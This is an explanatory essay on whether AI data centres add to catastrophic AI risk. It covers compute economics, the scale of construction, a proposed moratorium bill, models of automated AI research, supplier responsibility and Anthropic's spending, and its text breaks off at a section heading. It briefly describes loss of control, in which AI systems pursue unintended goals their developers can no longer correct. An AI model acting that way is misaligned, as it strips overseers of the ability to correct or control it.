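# Data centres as a contributor to catastrophic AI risk: why computing infrastructure is treated as part of the capability race

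## Data centres and the claim that they add to AI risk

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses, powers and cools the specialised chips on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators hold that a new one adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe, much as a new laboratory or a larger research team would. They reason that developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to make AI more capable. Others who fear the same catastrophe accept that premise but doubt that stopping construction would do much good.

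### What a data centre holds and what it does

AI chips are processors that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Servers hold the chips, racks hold the servers, and fast network links join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A group of chips that works as a single system is called a cluster. Clusters also need heavy equipment for cooling and power. According to *Colossus 2*, a site history that the research group Epoch AI compiled from satellite images and company filings, the Memphis campus of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts (MW) of cooling. It also had a battery plant, and gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi.

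Two common measures of a data centre's size are IT power and computing capacity. IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts, that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used model) that would do the same work. For a training run, researchers count the total floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

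Developers use this hardware for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. In experiments, researchers try out a new design, dataset or training method, often before they commit to a large training run. Inference, the use the public knows best, means running the finished model, usually in many copies at once, for customers or for the developer's own research. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

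The same campus can do all three kinds of work and serve more than one company. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as well as its owner. A building permit therefore shows very little about what the chips will be used for.

### The catastrophe and the race

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI leads to deaths on a very large scale, or to a lasting loss of human control over the future. In mass-casualty misuse, people use a capable model to build a weapon or carry out an attack that would otherwise be beyond them. In loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. In a 2026 essay, Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centres and is "very worried" about advanced AI, adds the dangers that a small group could use AI to make its own rule permanent and that society could drift into dependence on AI processes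 that nobody can follow. He acknowledges that well-informed people rate these dangers anywhere from impossible to almost certain. All of these dangers grow with capability, since a weak model could not, for example, help a terrorist design a pathogen.

A capability race is a contest in which companies or states each try to have the most capable AI first, because each expects to lose money or power by coming second. It can raise the risk even if no one wants it to, because a competitor may pull ahead while a company or state spends a month on testing. Some heads of AI companies describe their position in roughly these terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes remarks by two of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and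 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. These remarks commit them to little while the condition remains unmet, but they are consistent with a race that no participant can leave on its own.

### Three different claims

When people say that data centres add to this risk, they may mean that compute is an input to capability, as staff are. A developer with more chips can train larger models and test more ideas. Economists describe this with a production function, in which research output depends on both labour and compute. There is good evidence that developers treat compute this way. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Sastry and colleagues observe that the performance of general-purpose models improves predictably as developers use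 more of it. But they also note that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly the amounts of data and compute that had been available before, and that some specialised systems do impressive work with far less compute than the leading models need. Knowing that compute is an input is therefore not enough to tell how much progress another cluster would produce.

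A stronger claim is that an additional data centre brings dangerous capability closer. For a particular data centre to do this, its chips must go to a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. The developer must also have had no easy alternative to that data centre. Masley argues that a company refused in one county usually finds another, and that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses. Masley knew of none that local opponents had blocked.

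Masley also expects restrictions on new sites to fall mainly on deployment, so that the public would pay more for slower AI while the large training runs went ahead. This seems the weaker part of his argument. A developer short of chips for its customers can take them from research, or turn customers away and lose revenue that would have paid for the next cluster. Inference can also speed up research directly when a developer uses its own models to do it. Epoch AI notes that greater capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models, so the case that a data centre adds to risk is stronger for a record-breaking campus than for an ordinary one.

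The third claim is that building data centres is a move in a race, to which rivals respond. The announcement of a giant campus might lead competitors to order more chips even if the campus opened late or stood half empty. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, who said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft regard AI compute as a market in which the winner takes all or most, and that "none of them is willing to lose." Luria is describing a contest for customers, which may or may not be a contest for the most dangerous capability. The fact that the four companies' spending rose together also does not show that one company's plans caused another's, because all four could be reacting to the same demand. Better evidence would be a rival that changed its plans because of a particular building.

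Either of these claims could be true of a data centre without the other. A secret cluster could speed up a developer's research without provoking any competitors. A widely publicised campus could set off a round of competitive building even if it ended up being used to recommend videos, which would add nothing to dangerous capability by itself.

### The scale of construction

In February 2026 Day and Bang reported that the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion on capital projects that year, some 60 per cent more than in 2025. The total may now reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The same figures show that the four spent $207 billion in a single quarter, up from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026)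 includes Oracle and puts the quarterly figure at $230.4 billion, or about $2.5 billion a day. Chips and server sites take the largest share of this money, but some goes to projects other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion in cash they took in from operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was the first such shortfall since 2011. PYMNTS cites a November survey by Bank of America in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months. The build-out could therefore slow for financial reasons unrelated to safety.

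The largest single sites now need about a gigawatt (1,000 MW), enough for around a million American homes. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 6 November 2026) ranks the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which puts the site first in both power and computing capacity. The largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled roughly every seven months since. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

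Together, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. However, the sites' average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity.

Chinese sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI published a study of the Horinger site by Ben Cottier on 6 November 2026. The figures below for the Chinese site come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Those for Colossus 2 date from August 2026, before the latest increase. The last two rows are calculated by dividing figures in the other rows.

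| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, at 18 per cent of the cost, but only 7 per cent of the compute, because Huawei's Ascend processors do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, and Epoch AI estimates that its 2026 output provides less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia's. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that the bottleneck is chips in China and electricity in the West. Megawatts are therefore a poor way to compare countries' progress in building data centres.

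The estimate for Horinger is rough. *AI data centers updates* records that on the day of publication Epoch AI lowered it from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, and cut its figure for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000. Even if Horinger had twice the estimated capacity, it would have only about a seventh of the capacity of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the two countries, however. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for the two sites. For the argument about racing, this means that a rival may want to respond to a build-out but lack the chips to do so.

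### From the "AI triad" to a bill in Congress

The idea that compute drives AI progress is older than the current campaign against data centres. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2020 work by Buchanan with the phrase "AI triad" for data, algorithms and compute, the three technical inputs, and they add the people who use them. In 2024 they argued that compute is the input governments can most easily control. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large clusters are hard to hide. They listed changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of this control, without recommending it, and advised governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

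Early calls to slow AI down concerned training. In 2023, more than a thousand scientists and industry figures asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By March 2026, the proposed halt had moved to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres, to last until national safeguards are in place. Gizmodo reported that the bill would cover facilities that develop or operate AI models at scale, as well as those with a peak load above 20 MW that have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The largest campuses have about fifty times the power of the 20 MW threshold.

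The senator's announcement makes two of the three claims. It says that halting construction would "slow down the development of AI", which assumes that additional data centres bring more capable systems closer. It also says that banning exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards would then end a global race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet". The announcement also asks for protection against job losses, higher electricity prices and environmental damage. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) introduced the bill in terms of workers, consumers and the environment, and judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

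Complaints about water, noise and electricity bills do not depend on what a data centre's chips compute. A data centre that stored holiday photographs could need the same cooling fans and put the same load on the grid. Moving the project to another county relieves the neighbours but does not change any catastrophic risk. The local complaints and the catastrophic risk are connected mainly through electricity, because a shortage of power delays new clusters. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* mentions both the homeowner who blames AI for a rising bill and the AI company that warns that the United States could lose its race with China because of energy. A remedy for the homeowner can even work against someone worried about catastrophe, because a developer that brings its own generators may spare the local grid and get its chips running sooner.

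## Economic theory: chips and researchers as joint inputs

If AI research has a production function with compute and labour as inputs, economists should be able to estimate how much ten times as many chips would speed up research, compared with ten times as many people. The answer depends mostly on how easily chips and people can replace each other.

### How compute becomes capability

A model's capability depends partly on training compute. It also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how far the developer's methods make that compute go. If a new method halves the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the two:

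C = f(A × T)

C stands for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. The function f rises with the product A × T, which researchers call effective compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling T. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. With the slope they use, ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points. That is roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher.

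Algorithmic efficiency grows through research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe its growth with an equation of a kind that economists also apply to other technologies:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency increases, R is research effort and θ (theta) is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A value below 1 means that each further percentage improvement is harder than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling research effort yields less than double the progress, because some teams repeat each other's work.

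Research effort, in turn, combines labour with the compute that a developer uses for experiments:

R = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The most important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other; ρ (rho) is just a convenient way of writing σ. If σ is above 1, chips and people are substitutes, so a developer short of chips can get by with cleverer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping unless the other grows too. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas case. When σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer.

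Whitfill and Wu find both possibilities reasonable in advance. More researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But researchers eventually have to test an idea at scale, and more thinking can't replace that test.

A researcher enters these equations only as part of L. A chip can be part of T or E, but not both at once. A data centre can therefore increase capability directly, which a research team cannot do. With ten times the training compute, a developer has ten times the effective compute for its next model, even without any new ideas. But chips wear out and become obsolete, while an improvement in A raises the value of every later training run, including those of competitors who copy it.

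Multiplying A by T may understate how much depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms have helped large models most, with efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. As an extreme illustration, they consider the formula C = min(A, T) × T, in which capability stops rising once training compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Some progress that appears to come from researchers would then depend on data centres. But researchers may have developed methods that suit huge training runs because they expected such runs to happen. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as many university laboratories already do.

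### Ten times the chips or ten times the people

Suppose chips and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and E, L and therefore R all start at 1. A developer then gets ten times the experimental compute but hires nobody. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research effort rises to the square root of ten, or 3.2 times its old level. With an elasticity of 2.58 it rises to 4.6 times its old level, and if the inputs are perfect complements it does not rise at all. Because the weights are equal, increasing staff tenfold with no extra chips gives the same three results.

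Whitfill and Wu obtained two estimates from company data, one of 2.58 and one close to zero, so both ends of the range have some empirical basis. The table also includes an elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The last column reverses the example and shows how many staff the developer would need to keep research effort unchanged after losing nine-tenths of its experimental compute.

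| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after one input grows tenfold | Staff needed after losing nine-tenths of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | unchanged | no number is enough |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 2.4 times | no number is enough |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times as many |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate) | 4.6 times | 2.5 times as many |

The comparison between a data centre and a research team works best in the Cobb-Douglas case, where tenfold growth in either has the same effect and a developer can make up for a loss of chips only by hiring on the same scale. With perfect complements, an additional data centre adds nothing to research unless the developer also finds people to use it, and no amount of hiring can overcome a shortage of chips. At an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, extra chips speed up research the most, but a developer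 that lost most of its chips could recover by expanding its research team to two and a half times its size.

The claim that chips can do the work of research staff is in tension with the claim that withholding chips would stop the research. If chips can easily replace researchers, then researchers can also easily replace chips, and a moratorium would slow research less. A moratorium would slow research most if chips and researchers were complements, but then an extra data centre would be a poor substitute for a research team.

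The extreme results are also somewhat doubtful. At an elasticity of 2.58, the formula implies that a developer could give up all experimental compute if it roughly tripled its staff, which is hard to believe because AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a similar problem with estimates from the rest of the economy. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change that ratio by many powers of ten.

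The effect of a small change in compute depends mainly on the weight γ and hardly at all on the elasticity. Ten per cent more experimental compute raises research effort by about 5 per cent in every row of the table except perfect complements. Cunningham and colleagues show that γ can be estimated from spending, because if a company minimises its costs, the weight of an input equals its share of research spending. A developer that spends as much on experimental compute as on researchers should therefore gain about as much from 10 per cent more chips as from 10 per cent more staff. This is probably the most useful comparison for judging a single data centre. The elasticity becomes important for a policy that would change the supply of chips severalfold.

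Whitfill and Wu also consider a version in which researchers learn mostly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of such experiments depends on the ratio of experimental to training compute rather than the number of chips, so a developer that doubled both kinds of compute would have larger models but no more experiments. New data centres would still raise capability through T, but they would not speed up the search for better methods. Whether more chips speed up that search therefore depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens at large scale. If a test at one-thousandth of the size is informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests.

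Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If algorithmic progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. The argument has some force, but the number of researchers also grew during those years, which may have compensated for having fewer experiments.

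### When chips become research staff

So far L has meant people. Once a model can do a researcher's job, Whitfill and Wu replace it with

L = H + (A × K)/c

where H is human labour, K is the available inference compute and c is the compute that one copy would need without further gains in efficiency. The fraction gives the number of copies. A developer can now enlarge its research staff by switching on more servers, and a better algorithm enlarges it again by fitting more copies onto the same chips. At this point the comparison between a data centre and a research team is literal.

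Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a staff could be. They put OpenAI's inference capacity at about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens during runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers employ thousands. On the central estimate, a data centre that added a tenth to OpenAI's inference capacity would add the equivalent of two million researchers.

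That figure holds only if models match the best human researchers and cost no more to run than today's, and if OpenAI devotes all its inference compute to research, leaving none for customers. Current models can do only part of the job. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that models completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff could complete, though some of these took the staff days.

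Counting copies also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and allows chips to help only with those that models can perform. Because the tasks complement each other, the ones left to humans limit total output. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, unlimited chips would raise research output to at most about twice what the human staff could achieve alone if models could do a quarter of the tasks, about six times if they could do half, and about 370 times if they could do nine-tenths. The research value of another data centre should therefore grow steeply as models improve.

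There is already some evidence of diminishing returns to running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human contributors, estimated at $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, diminished much more slowly. The test covers one narrow task, and the agents may have exhausted the ideas within their reach. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that 20 million copies would contribute as much as that many independent minds.

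Those copies would also need chips for their experiments. Forethought calculates that if experimental compute stayed fixed while labour became unlimited, progress could reach at most twice today's speed with an elasticity of 0.5, four times with 0.67 and 32 times with 0.83. At 1 or above there would be no limit. Forethought finds a limit below ten times implausible, because abundant skilled labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every piece of software involved. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments of a given capability. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

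Whichever estimate is right, automation makes the developer more dependent on data centres for its inputs. Before automation, it hired researchers and bought their equipment separately. With capable enough models, it gets both from the same data centres and has to decide how many chips should run AI researchers and how many should run their experiments.

### Whether progress could sustain itself

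If models help to find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable models, progress might speed up without any new chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In the notation above, their condition for it is

φ + λ × m × s > 1

where m is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The product λ × m × s measures the strength of the loop from algorithms to models and back to algorithms. Below 1, progress with fixed inputs gradually slows, because ideas become harder to find faster than models become better at finding them. At exactly 1 efficiency grows at a constant rate, and above 1 each advance makes the next one come sooner.

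To fill in the numbers, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as

λ/(1 − φ) × m × s > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year on the estimates the paper uses, so the fraction is about 1. The paper's value for s is 6.5, with m measured as the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index. The condition therefore requires m to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

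Nobody has measured m directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, assuming that the benefit was close to zero in February 2025. Claude gained 16 points after that date, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

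The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent would exceed it. However, technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over the 16 points comes to only about 4 per cent per point. The finding that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore looks fairly sound for the period it covers. It is less reassuring about late 2026, because the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI's contribution to research was rising, and Anthropic's jump from 1 to 26 per cent happened mostly after the survey.

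If models took over research completely, effort would grow roughly in line with algorithmic efficiency, and the acceleration would sustain itself only if the return to research exceeded 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three ranges extend below 1. If the return stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Tadepalli separates the efficiency of running models from their ability to do new tasks, and estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but this figure reflects the spread of the published estimates, and Tadepalli declines to call it a probability.

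All of these conditions hold the number of chips constant, so if the loop could sustain itself, a developer would need no new buildings for progress to accelerate. A ban on construction would leave the developer with fewer copies and experiments than it wanted, and perhaps a slower start, but the loop could still run on existing chips. Chan and colleagues therefore ask for closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated AI research, including ways to pause particular jobs.

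If the loop is too weak, rapid progress requires a continuing supply of new inputs, and data centres matter as a source of them. They matter most if compute and labour are complements. Whitfill and Wu show that, in that case, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require φ to exceed 1, meaning that human researchers could set one off without help from AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

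Data centres could also help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Capable models bring in revenue and investment, which developers use to buy more chips and build more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model but leave it out of the calibration because they expect it to work more slowly. Even a data centre that only serves customers is part of the loop. Local opposition could interrupt it, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

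### Whether suppliers share the responsibility

If chips and researchers both contribute to dangerous capability, the people who provide the chips may share responsibility for the danger with the researchers. Among people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously, much of the discussion has concerned careers. In *Anonymous advice*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose work that benefits the world, 11 experts consider whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances it.

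Contributors disagree widely about how harmful it is to advance AI. One argues that advancing AI before anyone knows how to control it mainly hastens a catastrophe, and that the benefits of being an insider are small by comparison. Another lists better hardware, along with better model designs and training methods, as work that removes obstacles to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). That contributor thinks published work of this kind is probably harmful overall, "but not obviously so". Under both views, contributing a faster chip is morally no different from contributing an idea.

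80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* starts from the same premise but recommends the field to some people. It warns that work in the chip industry could unintentionally speed up AI. It also argues that governments will need hardware experts to forecast progress, design monitoring schemes and build security features into chips, and it suggests companies such as Nvidia as places to learn. In mid-2023 the author estimated that between 13 and 32 people were doing such work full time out of concern for existential risk. With so few, one more specialist could affect governance much more than one more engineer at Nvidia would affect the supply of chips. The advice depends on people leaving industry afterwards, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that high salaries may make this difficult.

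The usual defence of someone who takes such a job is that another person would do it anyway. One of the anonymous experts calculates that one more researcher increased the field by a six-thousandth in 2021, when about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another contributor replies that AI talent is extremely concentrated, with the best researchers accounting for a large part of the field's progress. The defence seems nearly complete for an electrician on a construction site. But the expert who made the calculation says the defence does not excuse large laboratories or funders. It does not obviously excuse large builders either, since Colossus 2 alone has 6 to 8 per cent of the IT power in Epoch AI's directory of 99 sites, depending on which of Epoch's estimates one uses.

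Whether a large builder is replaceable depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, a company that cancels its order frees them for the next customer, and the total number in use stays the same. If electricity is scarce, a company that gives up a site with a power connection may leave chips waiting in a warehouse. Chipmakers are harder to replace than any of their customers. Huawei, for example, makes far too few chips to fill the gap quickly if Nvidia stopped selling. The defence that someone else would do the same also has a general weakness, because everyone in a long supply chain can offer it. If it excused them all, nobody would be at fault for a catastrophe to which thousands of people had knowingly contributed.

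Suppliers can also argue that the developer's decisions come between their product and any harm. The developer chooses what to train, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it, and people generally bear less responsibility for a risk that someone else freely decides to take. This argument is stronger for a company that sells concrete to anyone than for a chip designer, because AI chips are specialised and, as 80,000 Hours points out, developers cannot in practice train frontier models on general-purpose ones. It is also weaker for a builder that knows its customer in advance, as with Anthropic at New Carlisle. As landlord, the builder could write safety conditions into the contract, and choosing not to looks more like taking part in the developer's decision.

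Suppliers and laboratories have similar intentions. Neither wants a catastrophe, and both want revenue, prestige or useful products. One of the anonymous experts accuses AI companies of recklessness, comparing them to people who pull an asteroid towards the Earth in the hope of making a profit. Recklessness depends on what a person believes, so the charge applies more strongly to the head of a laboratory who publicly warns of disaster and goes on building than to pension fund managers who have never taken the warnings seriously, even if the fund's money pays for more chips. An investor who has the same fears as the laboratory head, but finances the laboratory to win the race, can't plead disbelief. Another contributor says that raising money for a laboratory is a job with unusually large effects on capabilities, and is probably harmful unless the person has good reason to trust that laboratory's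 approach to safety.

The best argument for building data centres is that the same chips do a great deal of good by answering ordinary customers' questions, helping to look for medicines and running experiments on AI safety. Chan and colleagues expect that faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and suggest that governments could allocate compute to safety research and neglected diseases. Laboratories can make a similar argument about their staff. Several of the anonymous experts observe that safety and capability research overlap, and one thinks the distinction is often too vague to guide decisions.

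A specialist in drug discovery cannot quickly become an expert in training language models, but a cluster of chips can switch from one task to the other as soon as its owner decides. A promise of medical use therefore gives little assurance unless it binds the owner. Even if the chips are used equally for beneficial and dangerous work, the benefits may not offset the dangers. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

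Building early might even make the world safer. The expert who counts hardware among the obstacles to general AI also suggests that heavy spending on large models now leaves less room for a sudden jump later, which gives institutions longer to adapt to systems just short of human ability. Another contributor thinks fewer developers would be involved if the critical period came sooner. Both weigh these possible benefits against the lost time for safety research, and neither claims they settle the matter, so anyone who built early because of them would be putting other people at risk on uncertain grounds.

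Responsibility therefore seems to depend more on how much someone controls and knows than on whether they supply chips or ideas. Construction workers and local utilities have little control or knowledge. Chip designers, cloud companies and major investors have a good deal of both, so they share responsibility for the danger if it is real. A laboratory usually bears more because it also decides what to do with the chips. The same company often fills several of these roles. SpaceXAI, which shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, is a laboratory, a builder and a supplier to one of its competitors.

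## Company records: what AI developers buy and what drives their progress

Until recently, outsiders had to rely on press leaks to work out what frontier developers spend on chips and staff. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its share offering, which included audited figures for its spending on both.

### What the money buys

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This was about four times what it spent on staff over the same period, which TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts at $4.8 billion. The gap is widening, as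 the nine-month compute bill rose by 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), while headcount grew by about 170 per cent in a year, to roughly 5,300.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and free access took at most $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how much went to each of these three.

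The table compares these figures with those of three other developers. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, from their share-offering documents. The OpenAI figures are based on press reports. Anthropic's half-year staff costs are its nine-month total minus its third-quarter costs.

| Developer and period | Training and research compute | Compute for serving users | All staff |
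|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | up to $3.0 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | no figure |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million |

At all three companies with figures for staff costs, research compute cost more than the entire workforce, from about twice as much at Anthropic to three times as much at MiniMax. Anthropic's compute figure includes some office use of Claude unrelated to research.

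Spending estimates based on news reports seem accurate enough for rough comparisons. Epoch AI made such estimates for Anthropic before the company published its accounts. Its figure for 2025 compute spending, $6.8 billion, was 7 per cent too low, and its figure for total expenses was 23 per cent too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

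Compute's share of research spending in Anthropic's accounts also gives a rough estimate of γ, the weight of compute in the production function. With $5.93 billion for compute and $3.1 billion for staff, that share is about two-thirds. But the staff figure is too low because it omits a large class of share awards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have booked another $2.9 billion for these awards if the offering had closed on 30 June. Employees earned some of that in earlier years, but even with all of it added, compute's share is still about half.

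With a weight between a half and two-thirds, 10 per cent more compute would raise research effort by about 5 to 6.5 per cent. This range is crude because the compute figure includes final training runs, which do not count as research effort, and the staff figure includes sales staff. These errors bias the weight in opposite directions. The method also assumes that Anthropic can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. If it can't, an extra chip is worth more to its research than it costs, and the true weight is higher.

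### Research or customers

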